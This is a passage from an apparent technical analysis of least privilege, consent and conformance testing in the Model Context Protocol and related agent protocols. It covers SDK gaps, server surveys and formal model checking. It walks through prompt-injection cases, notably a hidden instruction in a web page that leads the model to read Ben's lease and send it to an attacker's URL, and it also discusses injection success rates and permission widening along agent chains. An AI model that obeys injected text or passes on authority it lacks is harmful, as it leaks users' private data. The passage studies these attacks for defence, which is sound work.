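A map of scopes doesn't stop a client from requesting all of them. What the client requests depends on the server's first reply, which SHOULD name the scope the request needs. If it does, the client SHOULD request that scope, and a tester acting as the server can see whether the client asks for any others. If the reply names no scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list.

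Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* justifies this by arguing that a general-purpose client can't know what a particular server's scopes mean. The user and the authorization server can decide on the consent page instead. This describes the client's position fairly, but I would not count the outcome as least privilege.

The same guide warns that users decline dialogs with too many scopes, and its first "common mistake" is publishing every possible scope on that list. If the mail server does this and also leaves the scope out of its first reply, a client that follows all the advice will request full access before the user has asked for anything, even though neither the client nor the server has violated a MUST requirement.

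The guide also gives conflicting advice on later requests. It tells servers to be precise about the scopes they demand, but its "recommended approach" adds related scopes that often work together, to spare users repeated prompts. Its "extended approach" adds scopes that the client may need soon. A tester can't treat a broad demand as a fault when the official advice permits it.

Binding rules would remove much of this latitude. Servers would have to name a scope in the first reply, no broader than the published map requires for that operation, and clients could request nothing beyond that scope. A tester could check each rule by comparing one message with another. However, users would see more consent pages, and those who see many may stop reading them.

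Early attempts at narrow scopes also ran into plain bugs. Soormally reports in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* that the software company WunderGraph gave each operation its own scope and tried this with the official TypeScript example client. The client connected with `employees:read` and fetched a list of employees. When it then tried to change a record, the server required `employees:write`. The client requested a new token with only that scope, so it lost the read permission. The next read failed, so the client requested `employees:read` and lost the write permission. The browser opened consent pages in an endless loop.

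Under the specification then in force, servers were supposed to repeat the scopes a client already had, but clients had no rule for whether to add new scopes or replace the old ones. In the July 2026 text, servers need only name the scopes for the current operation, and clients request these together with the ones they requested before. The official suite includes a scenario for this kind of scope upgrade, in which a simulated server requires a wider scope when the client calls a tool.

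The fix makes narrow scopes workable, but the permissions now only accumulate. If the assistant archives an email on Monday, it may still hold the full scope on Friday, when the user wants a summary of unread mail. The text has no rule for giving scopes up. SamMorrowDrums noted that it did not even specify whether a client should keep its accumulated scopes after a completely new login, and asked for a binding rule either way. A test could use a clock to check a time limit on elevated scopes.

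### Consent on the page and in the user's head

The front page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." This "must" is not binding, because it is in lower case and the conventions on the same page make such words binding only in capitals. The specification then states that MCP can't enforce such principles at the protocol level, and recommends, with a SHOULD, that developers build robust consent flows.

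Stricter rules apply to proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to one outside service. The outside service sees the proxy as a single client, and this creates an opening for attackers:

1. A user approves the proxy once, and the outside service stores a cookie in the browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
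4. The proxy sends the resulting login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the user's account.

To prevent this, a proxy MUST obtain consent separately for each client. Its consent page MUST identify the client by name, list the scopes and show where the tokens will go. A tester can check all of this with a browser and two clients, by approving one client and seeing whether the proxy still asks for consent for the other.

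That covers whether the user got a chance to refuse. Informed consent also depends on what the user understood, and a tester would need to study people to find that out. A page that displays "full" may satisfy the rule even if the user doesn't know that "full" includes emptying the trash.

Some companies want to take the decision about scopes away from the user. Under a draft extension for businesses, the company's login provider grants scopes according to a central policy, and employees see no consent page. *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare*, by the security firm Doyensec, objects that a model could then obtain any scope the policy allows, even one irrelevant to the task. Teleport, which sells access-control software, sponsored the work, but the objection follows from the design, because the policy considers who the client is and not what the employee asked for. However, an assessor can read a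 central policy in advance and see the most that each client could obtain, whereas there is no comparable document when employees click through consent pages.

### The model inside the host

Whether an assistant keeps to the user's task depends mostly on the model and little on the protocol. A tester can still check this by setting a task whose required operations are known. For example, the tester connects the host to a simulated mail server, grants full access, hides an instruction in an email from the landlord (a prompt injection), and asks the assistant what the landlord wrote. The assistant fails if it archives or forwards anything.

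Testing a model can give different results from run to run because the model may respond differently to the same input, so the tester can only estimate a failure rate. A token check is ordinary code, so one call per operation and token is usually enough to show whether it works, except for faults that depend on timing.

Suppose the assistant passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

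(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the tester can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. An assistant that meets a million hidden instructions could still obey 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the assistant will meet in use. An attacker breaks both assumptions by trying different wordings and reusing the ones that work. A model that fails on one input in a million may fail nearly every time on that input, and an attacker needs to find that input only once. Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts, and succeeds 1% of the time, has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

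Results also differ between models using the same protocol. Maloyan and Namiot tested attacks through sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server send prompts to the host's model. The attacks succeeded in 58% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71% against GPT-4o and 72% against Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so these rates are out of date. But a certificate for the host's message handling would have been the same for each model and would not have shown this difference.

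The host can put a fixed barrier around the model. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes the host as the point that enforces policy, by intercepting calls such as "delete file" and requiring approval. According to the research it surveys, human approval is the main defence against agents' mistakes and often the only one. A tester could check this barrier without statistics by replacing the model with a script that always requests a forbidden call and seeing whether the host stops it. This requires a host that accepts a substitute model and a tester who can see the host's screen. MCP's conformance suite has neither, and SEP-2484 exempts behaviour that the other party can't observe.

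### How far the testable parts limit the damage

Arguably, none of this makes the 36 calls less worthwhile. Saltzer and Schroeder valued least privilege mainly because it limits damage, and a tested refusal does that however badly the model behaves. If Ben had granted only the read scope, the hidden line in his email could not have archived anything. The tester wouldn't need to know what Ben wanted or how often the model obeys strangers. The NSA found many servers that lack authentication or don't distinguish reading from writing, so these tests would probably catch many real faults.

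The reply is right only to the extent that the grant is narrow. The server blocks eight of the 12 operations when given a read token but none when given a full token, and it passes the same tests either way. Even the four read operations can do serious harm in a mailbox that receives password-reset links, particularly if the assistant can send what it finds through another server.

Testing only refusals could also encourage broader grants. A mail server with a single "full" scope is tested with 24 calls, compared with 36 for a server with two scopes. The single-scope server can't confuse one scope with another, and its users will never get stuck in WunderGraph's loop, so it is the safer design for a developer who wants a perfect score. An assessor could counter this by publishing the average excess beside the test score. The single-scope server would then show 24 out of 24 with an average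 excess of 11, and the two-scope server 36 out of 36 with 8.3.

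## Software kits, reference servers and how far deployed servers comply

A developer can build a working MCP server without reading the specification, because the SDK decodes each message, checks it and passes it to the developer's code. The developer therefore gets only the checks that the SDK's maintainers wrote.

### How a missing check spreads

When a server asks the host's model for help, it can state how much cost should matter in choosing the model. The specification limits this value to between 0 and 1. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the Python SDK checked only that the value was a number, so it accepted 1001. A developer who relies on the SDK has no reason to expect such a value.

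An SDK can also hide a fault by filling in a default value when a message lacks a required field. The developer's code then can't tell that the sender left the field out.

Sun and colleagues compared the specification's machine-readable list of fields with what each SDK enforces, and tested each mismatch by giving the SDK an invalid value. For rules written only in prose, they used a language model to look for missing checks, then reviewed the possible gaps it flagged against the wider code, running a test where they could. They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. Seven occur in both, for 25 distinct gaps in total. Most involve formatting, such as malformed web addresses, but one in the TypeScript SDK breaks a mandatory authorization rule.

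Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite. The suite mostly sends valid messages, so it can miss cases where an SDK accepts invalid ones. A test client built on the same SDK may also block a bad value before it reaches the server. Sun and colleagues avoided this by sending raw messages without an SDK.

They then tried three malformed values on 32 public servers written in TypeScript, run by companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted two malformed web addresses in the opening handshake used by older MCP versions. The third value was a malformed identifier in a request to read a document. Of the 21 servers that supported such requests, 15 rejected the identifier, five searched for the document and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the identifier. So servers don't inherit every gap in the SDK's checks. Developers seem to add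 checks where their own code uses a value and leave other checks to the SDK.

### One repair or one fault for many servers

The case for concentrating on SDKs rests largely on how few frameworks most servers use. In *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, a talk on a survey of 41,924 MCP servers, Dreyer (2026) reported that developers had built 73% of them, about 30,600, on just three frameworks. Dreyer concluded that fixing those three would fix the ecosystem.

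Some faults seem fixable in one place, the SDK. MCP requires each tool to have an input schema. According to Dreyer, the TypeScript SDK silently dropped one way of describing alternative inputs and published an empty schema instead. The Python SDK silently treated inputs of unspecified type as text. If an SDK reported an error instead, the developer would have to correct the schema before anyone used the tool.

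Under the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, maintainers who receive a security report about one SDK check whether the others have the same fault, so that they can publish all the fixes together.

An unsafe default in a software kit spreads as easily as a safe one. MCP forbids clients from sending a server any token that wasn't issued by that server's authorization server. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) found that the Python SDK's client checked only that it had a token and that the token hadn't expired. A host built on that client could therefore send one server's token to another. Its developer might never notice, because the connection to the right server would work normally.

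If an SDK has a fault, a server built with it has that fault from the day the developer releases the server until somebody installs a corrected version of the SDK, which may take years or never happen.

An SDK can't supply every check. It can refuse a token meant for another server, because that rule is the same everywhere. But only a mail server's developer can decide that archiving an email should need a narrower scope than emptying the trash. Fixing SDKs therefore helps most with the parts of least privilege that MCP already states precisely.

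### The 1,265 potential risks

Yang and colleagues found the token fault during the broadest published search for gaps in the SDKs. They counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 specification and looked for each one in all ten official SDKs.

Most MCP clauses require a program to do something under a certain condition, such as notifying the client when the list of tools changes. The researchers' program first listed each SDK's functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. A language model then used this list to find the code relevant to each clause and judged whether it implemented the clause. The whole search cost $541.87.

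The analysis flagged 1,270 clauses as missing from the SDKs. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses for each SDK. On average, 86% of the flagged clauses they checked were really missing, but for Python only 13 of 20 were. If each SDK's sample is representative, about 1,100 of the 1,270 flagged clauses are really missing.

Most of these omissions (995) concerned recommendations, options, or requirements that apply only in certain circumstances. The other 275 concerned clauses that bind every implementation.

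In the last step, Yang and colleagues counted an omission as a potential risk if it could let an attacker control what a message contains or when a program sends it. A language model applied this test and kept 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions, so the test did little to separate dangerous omissions from harmless ones. For example, the specification recommends that developers be able to configure how often a program sends pings, which are short messages that check whether a connection still works. The Python SDK had no such setting, so the omission counted as a risk of overload, and the SDK's maintainers gave it a low priority.

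The Python SDK had a function for notifying clients that a server's tools had changed, but adding a tool didn't call it. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a malicious server could therefore alter a tool's description without warning. Repairing the SDK wouldn't prevent this, because a malicious developer could remove the notification. The repair would mainly help honest developers who assume the SDK sends it.

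The researchers reported 26 of the findings, and maintainers acknowledged 20:

| Recipient | Reports | Acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python SDK | 20 | 15 |
| MCP's private security channel | 3 | 3 |
| Go SDK | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript SDK | 1 | 1 |

Python maintainers gave five of the reports high priority, and the token fault received the highest rating. They didn't acknowledge another five, which they marked as duplicates of the work on conformance testing. This is a good record for the Python SDK, but we can't infer much from it about the PHP SDK, which had the most flagged omissions (211) and received no reports.

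Sun and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. They also used a language model to look for missing behaviour in SDK code, and only five of the 39 possible gaps it flagged were confirmed on closer inspection. Often the check was already in another part of the code. Their standard was stricter, since they required evidence that the SDK allowed the forbidden action. The 1,265 are probably best read as places to look for problems.

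The maintainers seem to have read them that way. They told Yang and colleagues that many of the reports fit a then-open proposal for conformance testing, and invited them to contribute "runnable tests that demonstrate the compliance failure". A test is more useful to the project than a report because the maintainers can run it on all ten SDKs and again after every change.

### Flaws in the reference servers

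The MCP project also publishes reference servers. Some of these have had faults in the very code that limits access.

The filesystem server, for example, lets a user confine it to chosen folders. Earlier versions compared only the opening characters of a path, so permission for `bills` also covered a neighbouring folder called `bills-private`. The public vulnerability catalogue lists this fault as CVE-2025-53110. Users could also start the Git server for a single code repository, but it didn't check that later calls stayed inside that repository (CVE-2025-68145). The maintainers have since fixed both faults.

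A tester could have caught either fault by requesting something just outside the limit and checking that the server refused. But MCP's only relevant rule is the vague one about "proper access controls", and the official suite has no way to determine which folders a particular server is supposed to protect.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the reference server repository describes the servers as educational examples rather than production-ready software, and excludes vulnerability reports about them. The warning is reasonable, but it protects only people who read it. If someone has already copied the folder check into a new server, repairing the original won't fix the copy.

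### The dispute over launching local servers

To start a server on the user's computer, the SDK runs a command from the host's settings. If the user wrote the command, this is no different from starting any other program.

Some products let other people influence the settings. A web application might have a form for adding MCP servers, or an AI code editor might let its model edit the settings after the model reads a malicious page. Whoever controls the command in those settings can run any program on that machine. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, describes this as a critical flaw in MCP's design that every developer who uses the SDKs inherits. The company, which sells software that detects the pattern, ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten affected products.

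According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change the behaviour, calling it "expected" and saying that developers were responsible for checking what goes into the command. The Model Context Protocol project has a similar policy. It states that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user started it, and that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." (Stdio is the direct channel between a host and a local server.) But the policy addresses a somewhat different problem, in which a client and a server attack each other, whereas in OX Security's cases a third party chose which program to start.

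OX Security's best evidence is that many separate teams made the same mistake. When a library makes an error this easy, blaming each developer isn't very effective. OX Security listed only three of the ten products as patched. It wants the SDKs to run only commands from an approved list or a fixed manifest, and argues that this change alone would protect everyone downstream.

That promise is too strong, because one of the ten products, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands, and the researchers got around it by passing harmful arguments to a permitted command. A stricter SDK might also break legitimate products, since developers of local servers need to launch many different programs. The company's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is hard to assess because the behaviour is dangerous only where an outsider can influence the command.

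The behaviour looks like a poor default rather than a breach of MCP. An SDK that launches whatever it receives breaks no rule, so a conformance test could not fail it for doing so. The maintainers could still make the risky option harder to choose by accident, for instance by requiring developers to switch it on.

The larger problem for least privilege comes after launch, when a local server may run with the same privileges as the host and OAuth scopes don't restrict it. The policy leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. However, the project's Security Interest Group includes process isolation for local servers among its topics, according to Model Context Protocol.

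### What the Arcade survey counted

The survey behind Dreyer's talk is the largest study of MCP compliance so far. Dreyer is an engineer at Arcade, which sells authorization, server hosting and evaluation software for MCP, so the company benefits if people believe compliance is poor and hard to achieve. For the survey, Arcade used its own tools ToolBench, which scans a server's source code, and MCP Debugger, which tests running servers.

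Of the 41,924 servers, 6% passed every check, 9% failed one and 85% failed at least two. The headline figure of 94% combines the last two groups. Arcade also inspected 218,410 tools and found a broken input schema in 43,251, which Dreyer gives as 19%, though it is closer to 20%.

A broken schema is usually a nuisance rather than a security hole. In 23,716 cases, the schema was empty and did not declare its type. If a tool takes no inputs, this formal violation may have no effect. For other tools, the model has to guess what to send, and the server has no published description to check it against.

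The authorization checks matter more for access:

| What the server should do | Strength, according to Dreyer | Servers that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check which website a request comes from (the `Origin` header) | MUST | Over 80% |
| Publish metadata that tells clients where to log in | SHOULD | 67% |
| Include a `WWW-Authenticate` header, which explains how to log in | MUST | 24% |
| Reply with 401 when a request needs a login | MUST | 22% |

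The first two checks could account for nearly all of the 94% headline figure. Suppose that both applied to every server and that failing one didn't change a server's chance of failing the other. Then 20% × 33%, or about 7%, would pass both, and 93% would fail at least one. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and Dreyer's slides don't say how many servers each check applied to. But the calculation shows that two common omissions can produce a figure like 94% even if most servers get nearly everything else right.

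Dreyer's table of failures lists one of the two as only a recommendation. According to Dreyer's timeline, the specification recommended login metadata in June 2025 and made it mandatory in November. A server written between those dates could omit the metadata without violating a requirement, and the first MCP version had no authorization rules at all.

The failures reported at 22% and 24% are probably the more serious ones, but the missing denominators also matter most for them. A server meant to be public has no reason to reply with 401, so the rates are too high if Arcade counted such servers as failures. If it tested only servers that claim to use OAuth, roughly one in four gets the first step of the login wrong.

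Dreyer partly blamed limited testing. Dreyer's slides put the official suite at about four scenarios and list no tests for the `Origin` header, login metadata or input schemas. Four seems too low, because the Ruby SDK's server scored 83.3% in March 2026, which is impossible with four equally weighted tests. By July, Sun and colleagues could run 30 applicable scenarios against each SDK's server. Dreyer may have been counting groups of scenarios.

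The complaint that the authorization tests covered only clients was accurate and remained so for months. Dreyer also asked the project to map every requirement to a test. SEP-2484, dated six days before the talk, already required this for most new rules, but not for the older ones that caused Arcade's most common failures.

### Failures that are only version gaps

An auditor has to decide which version of the specification to test a server against. The developer of *mcpgantlet*, an open-source auditing tool, faced this decision in August 2026 with five public servers run by Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare, the AI company Cognition and an independent developer.

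All five servers targeted versions of the specification from March or June 2025, and none had adopted the July 2026 version. An audit against the July text would have reported about 40 violations of MUST requirements, but 26 of these concerned rules that didn't exist in the versions the servers were built for. Only about 14 were real, so the count would have been nearly three times the true number. The tool reports version gaps separately and doesn't fail a server for them.

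The finding about the `Origin` check still held after this correction. Browsers attach the `Origin` header to certain requests to identify the website that made them. If a server doesn't check the header, a malicious web page could use a visitor's browser to reach an MCP server on the visitor's computer or company network, where the server may trust anyone who can connect. The developer of *mcpgantlet* sent each server the same request twice, once without the header and once with the address of a made-up hostile site. Cloudflare's server rejected the second request, and the other four accepted it.

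*mcpgantlet* dates this requirement to March 2025, when the current web transport was introduced, which is earlier than Dreyer's timeline suggests. If that date is right, most of Arcade's `Origin` failures are real violations, though not necessarily dangerous ones. Three of the four servers that accepted the request are open to the public without a login, so an attacker would gain little by going through somebody else's browser.

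The developer's own server did worse than these. It failed six of eight mandatory checks, although the developer had studied the July revision, reviewed the code and put the server into use. It still answered the opening handshake that the July revision had removed, while advertising support for that revision. A client could have treated it as an older server and switched to the older rules without reporting an error. The test took a few seconds and found faults the developer had missed, so studying the specification doesn't seem to be enough to ensure compliance either.

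Fixes may also spread slowly. If companies as large as those running the five servers use versions more than a year old, a better SDK default could take a long time to reach servers already in use.

### Independent measurements of authorization

Two studies measured authorization on live servers in 2026 and reported very different headline figures. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through search engines for internet-connected machines. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 servers over four scans in July and tested 414 of them.

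| Measurement | Servers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues, no authentication | 7,973 | 40.55% |
| Zhou and colleagues, no OAuth | 7,973 | 69.55% |
| Padilla, no OAuth | 414 | 91.8% |
| Padilla, tools open without any credential (third scan) | 464 | 22.8% |

Many of the servers in Padilla's 91.8% used a fixed token or an API key instead of OAuth, so the figure is not the share of servers with no protection, though it will often be misread that way. Padilla also excluded from the tests any server that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which removed many of the better-protected ones. In the one scan that counted unprotected servers, 106 of 464 servers let anyone call their tools.

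The 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues is the better estimate for servers visible on the public internet, though it can't include those inside company networks. Most of the open servers that the researchers examined in a random selection were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database that its operator had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

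Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was in the automatic registration of new clients. A client tells the authorization server where to send the user's browser after login, and these servers accepted any address from an anonymous applicant. An attacker can therefore register their own address and send a victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim agrees, the login code goes to the attacker. On 72 servers, the consent page also did not show where the code would go.

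The researchers started with 2,428 OAuth servers and excluded those they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls. The 119 that remained may well be less secure than average. Zhou and colleagues also urge the MCP project to change its restrictions on return addresses from a SHOULD to a MUST. By their account, then, the most common flaw they found violates a recommendation rather than a requirement. A server could pass a test of every mandatory rule and still have this flaw, which exposes its users' accounts to takeover.

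None of the study's nine flaw types is a failure to check a token's audience or scope, so the study doesn't measure how often servers skip those checks.

Of the 464 servers confirmed in Padilla's third scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. A server may disappear because of an outage or a change of address, so the scans can't confirm Padilla's inference that developers release servers without a security review. But if servers do come and go this quickly, a certifier would often finish assessing a server after its developer had abandoned it.

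### Measuring excess permissions

It is harder to measure whether a server has more access than it needs, because this doesn't show in the messages. Researchers have looked at the source code and setup instructions instead.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a tool that searches the code of Python servers for risky capabilities, such as file access, network requests and command execution. The tool can also run a server in an isolated environment and monitor its behavior. Somebody still has to decide whether a capability is excessive, since file access is necessary for a backup tool but not for a calculator.

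*MAP* (2026) makes that decision easier by focusing on servers that connect to databases. The researchers started with 10,862 MCP server records, identified 272 code repositories that use a relational database and obtained 254 of them. They compared the database privileges that each server's setup instructions request with the operations in its code. For example, they count a reporting server as over-provisioned if it only reads data but its instructions call for an account that can also change data.

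This comparison doesn't require anyone to know what the user wants. It replaces N, the permissions that a task needs in the mail server example, with all the permissions that the server's code could ever use. If the server can do the task, this larger set includes everything in N, so the method never overstates the excess but often understates it. For example, a mail server that can empty the trash would count as needing that permission even when the user only wants to archive one email.

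Excess database permissions matter because an agent can influence the database commands that some servers generate. If the server's account can delete records, a delete command will succeed even if the server is meant only for reports. An assessor could find this problem by reading the instructions before anyone installs the server, but a tester who sees only MCP messages would have to trigger a deletion to find it.

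## Faults in the specification and in combined protocols

If a specification lacks a rule, every product can pass its conformance tests and all of them can have the same fault.

A2A, the protocol through which one agent gives tasks to another, has such a fault. It requires agents to check that a client may use a task, but it has no such rule for the conversation the task belongs to. An agent can identify a continuing conversation by a `contextId`, and a client that supplies this identifier can start a new task in that conversation. Suppose a travel company's agent is planning a trip for Ana and has received her passport details from her assistant. Another customer who learns the `contextId` can start a task in Ana's conversation and get answers that draw on those details, or leave messages that distort the answers Ana later receives. A tester could demonstrate both problems but would have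 no rule to cite against the company.

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports this flaw and ten others. The researchers assumed that every party obeyed every MUST and SHOULD and switched on every optional safeguard, so better conformance would fix none of the eleven. Language models did much of the searching, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The automated check accepted 15 distinct flaws, but four turned out to be impossible under existing rules.

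MCP may be open to a similar fault. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the client an identifier for it. Model Context Protocol advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket, but only in a passage marked non-binding.

### Searching a specification for unsafe runs

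AgentRFC, which Zheng and Zhang published in March 2026, includes a tool called AgentConform that searches specifications for such omissions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, presented its successor, AgentThread, in June. Both tools work in roughly the same way:

1. The researchers collect the specification, its schemas, the SDK code and the examples. They rank these sources so that the binding text wins when two of them disagree.
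2. Software helps them extract each clause that affects behaviour. They record whom the clause binds and whether it is a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY. MCP yielded 37 clauses.
3. They turn the clauses into possible steps, noting who can take each step, under what conditions and what it changes. They keep the steps that the protocol permits apart from ordinary events, such as a token expiring, and from an attacker's moves.
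4. A compiler writes the steps in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system moves from one state to another. It adds the safety properties as invariants, which are statements that have to be true in every state the system can reach.
5. A program called TLC tries the possible sequences of steps and returns the shortest one that makes an invariant false.
6. An adapter turns that sequence into real calls to an SDK, to see whether the SDK reaches the same bad state.

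The search covers only small systems. AgentThread stops after 12 operations, and its A2A model has four agents. A failure that TLC finds within these limits is still a failure in a larger system, but a longer run might break a property that holds in every run of 12 operations.

The replay in step 6 guards against mistakes in the formal model. The researchers also label failures caused by their own modelling separately from those caused by ambiguous text. A run in which the language model obeys a hidden instruction is possible, but TLC can't estimate how often this would happen because no step involves a real language model.

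### Permissions that grow along a chain of agents

One of the properties in AgentRFC limits what an agent can delegate:

D(A, B) ⊆ P(A)

Under the delegation rule, an agent may pass on only permissions that it had originally. Suppose Ana's assistant can read and archive her email, and it passes only the reading permission to a scheduling agent. The scheduling agent breaks the rule if it passes the archiving permission to a third agent. The model checker TLC found such a run in the A2A model, because nothing in A2A forbids it.

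Taken literally, the formula also forbids the scheduling agent from passing on the reading permission, because the agent didn't originally have that one either. A rule for chains would compare each grant with the previous one for the same task, so that G₃ ⊆ G₂ ⊆ G₁. This would keep permissions from widening but wouldn't require agents to narrow them. The rule would still hold if Ana's assistant and every later agent passed on all 12 permissions of the mail server from the earlier example.

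The scheduling agent can't create a token that the mail server would accept, but it could still pass on a permission it lacks. The danger is probably greatest when the third agent has its own broad access and archives email for anyone it trusts. To refuse an improper request, that agent would have to know who started the chain and what that person allowed. According to Lotfi and colleagues, A2A doesn't carry this information, and each agent can identify only its immediate caller.

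Requests for credentials have the same problem. If the third agent needs a login, its request passes back along the chain and appears to Ana to come from her own assistant. She can't tell which agent wants the credential, and a dishonest agent in the middle can keep a copy. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of who started the task and which agents have handled it, along with credentials that work only for one holder and one destination. A tester could then check the rule by giving an agent a record that permits only reading, asking it to archive an email and confirming that it refuses. The researchers reported this flaw and the one in Ana's travel conversation to the A2A project, and are working on changes with its steering committee.

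### Broken requirements, ignored recommendations and missing rules

When TLC finds an unsafe run, Zheng and colleagues look up which rule, if any, forbids it:

| Rule in the specification | Type of failure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUST | Broken requirement | MCP servers have to sanitise tool outputs, but the SDK passes on injected instructions unchanged |
| SHOULD | Ignored recommendation | MCP recommends logging, but the SDK keeps no complete record |
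| None | Missing rule | A2A sets no limit on what agents can delegate |

For a missing rule, somebody has to persuade the protocol's maintainers to write one.

The example of a broken requirement is weaker than it looks, because the MCP text puts the duty on servers, and an SDK cannot determine what a particular tool is supposed to return. The researchers' tests on three MCP reference servers are better evidence. All 11 injection patterns they tried passed through unchanged.

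Even for a server, the specification doesn't define "sanitise" precisely enough to test. A server that fetches web pages is supposed to return their text, which often includes instructions. If the server removed every sentence that tells the reader to do something, a recipe would lose its steps. A tester could check a narrower rule, such as requiring servers to remove text that is invisible on the page, but an attacker could then use visible text.

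Zheng and colleagues applied 11 checks to each of five protocols:

| Protocol | What it is for | Failed | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | Passing tasks between agents | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Identifying agents across networks | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Managing agents and their sessions | 8 | 2 | 1 |
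| Agent Client Protocol | Connecting code editors to coding agents | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 35 | 10 | 10 |

The 35 failures are faults in the specifications, and their number depends heavily on which checks the researchers chose. All five protocols failed the same four checks, which account for 20 of the 35 failures. These checks cover revoking credentials, obtaining consent, keeping a complete audit record and falling back to the safest behaviour after an error. AgentRFC's audit check requires at least as many log entries as messages. A protocol that leaves logging to the application will almost certainly fail it, even if every application built on that protocol keeps good logs.

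The two research teams also reached different conclusions about A2A's agent cards, where agents list their skills. A2A passed AgentThread's check on capability claims because AgentRFC had defined the property as a cryptographic link between a list of capabilities and the agent that declares it, and A2A supports signed cards. Lotfi and colleagues found a flaw in the same area, because a signature proves who published the card but not whether the agent has the skills. A dishonest agent could sign a card that advertises tax advice, receive people's financial records and return invented results without breaking any A2A rule. Both conclusions seem correct for the property each team chose.

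The paper's main results table lists 12 of the 35 failures as confirmed by tests on real code. Its test summary also lists several failures in ANP and the Agent Client Protocol as confirmed, so the number may be higher. The researchers ran 80 tests: 64 on the SDKs of single protocols, nine on combinations of protocols and seven on MCP's reference servers.

Some of these tests only inspect source code. The researchers used this method to show that an SDK has no function for asking the user's consent. Inspection is a reasonable way to establish that a function is absent, but a developer who uses the SDK can still add a consent dialog. Inspection therefore gives less information about finished products than a test that drives a running program into a bad state.

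The finding that closing an MCP session didn't revoke its credentials is already out of date. It was based on the November 2025 specification, and MCP no longer has sessions. The current specification still includes the duty to sanitise outputs.

### Two correct servers and one web page

A different kind of fault appears only when products work together. Zheng and colleagues take their main example from *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), in which the security company Snyk combined a server that fetches web pages with one that converts files to text. The file server in Snyk's demonstration also had its own fault, since fixed, because it didn't check which files it was allowed to read. The version here assumes that the server does check.

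Suppose Ben has given the file server access to a folder of household documents. He asks his assistant to summarise a web page about tenants' rights, and the page contains hidden text written by an attacker.

1. The fetch server retrieves the page, as requested.
2. The host adds the page to the model's context, and the model mistakes the hidden text for an instruction.
3. Following it, the model asks the file server for Ben's lease. The lease is in the permitted folder, so the server returns it.
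4. The model asks the fetch server for a page on the attacker's site, with the text of the lease included in the web address. The fetch server requests that address, and the attacker's machine records it.

The fetch server received two requests for web pages, and the file server received one request for a file it was allowed to read. If Ben had asked for a comparison of the page with his lease, the file server would have received the same request. A tester who examines either server alone will therefore find that it works as intended. The fetch server might detect that the second address is unusually long, but many legitimate addresses are too, and it cannot determine that the text came from a file.

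Ben needed a rule that stops a fetched page from causing a private file to be read and sent. Neither server can apply this rule, because each has access to only its own half of the exchange.

### Thirty failures in eight combinations

To find such faults systematically, Zheng and colleagues joined their models in pairs. They added a bridge, meaning the program that carries data from one protocol to the other, and wrote down the security obligations that should still hold across it:

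| Combination | Obligations | Failed | Tests on real code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | None |
| MCP servers in a chain | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | None |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | None |
| A2A across federated systems | 4 | 2 | None |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | 5, of which 4 by reading source code |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | None |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | None |
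| Total | 43 | 30 | 9 |

When MCP and A2A are combined, for example, a tool can return text containing a hidden instruction, which the bridge between the protocols passes to an agent that delegates work. That agent then grants more authority than it received. Neither protocol's log records the full sequence of events, because the bridge lies outside both.

Six of the eight combinations, including this one, exist only as models. The researchers had to write the bridge's behaviour themselves wherever neither specification defines it. The 30 failures therefore show that the specifications allow an unsafe bridge, but not how many bridges in use are unsafe, since a careful developer can add the missing checks.

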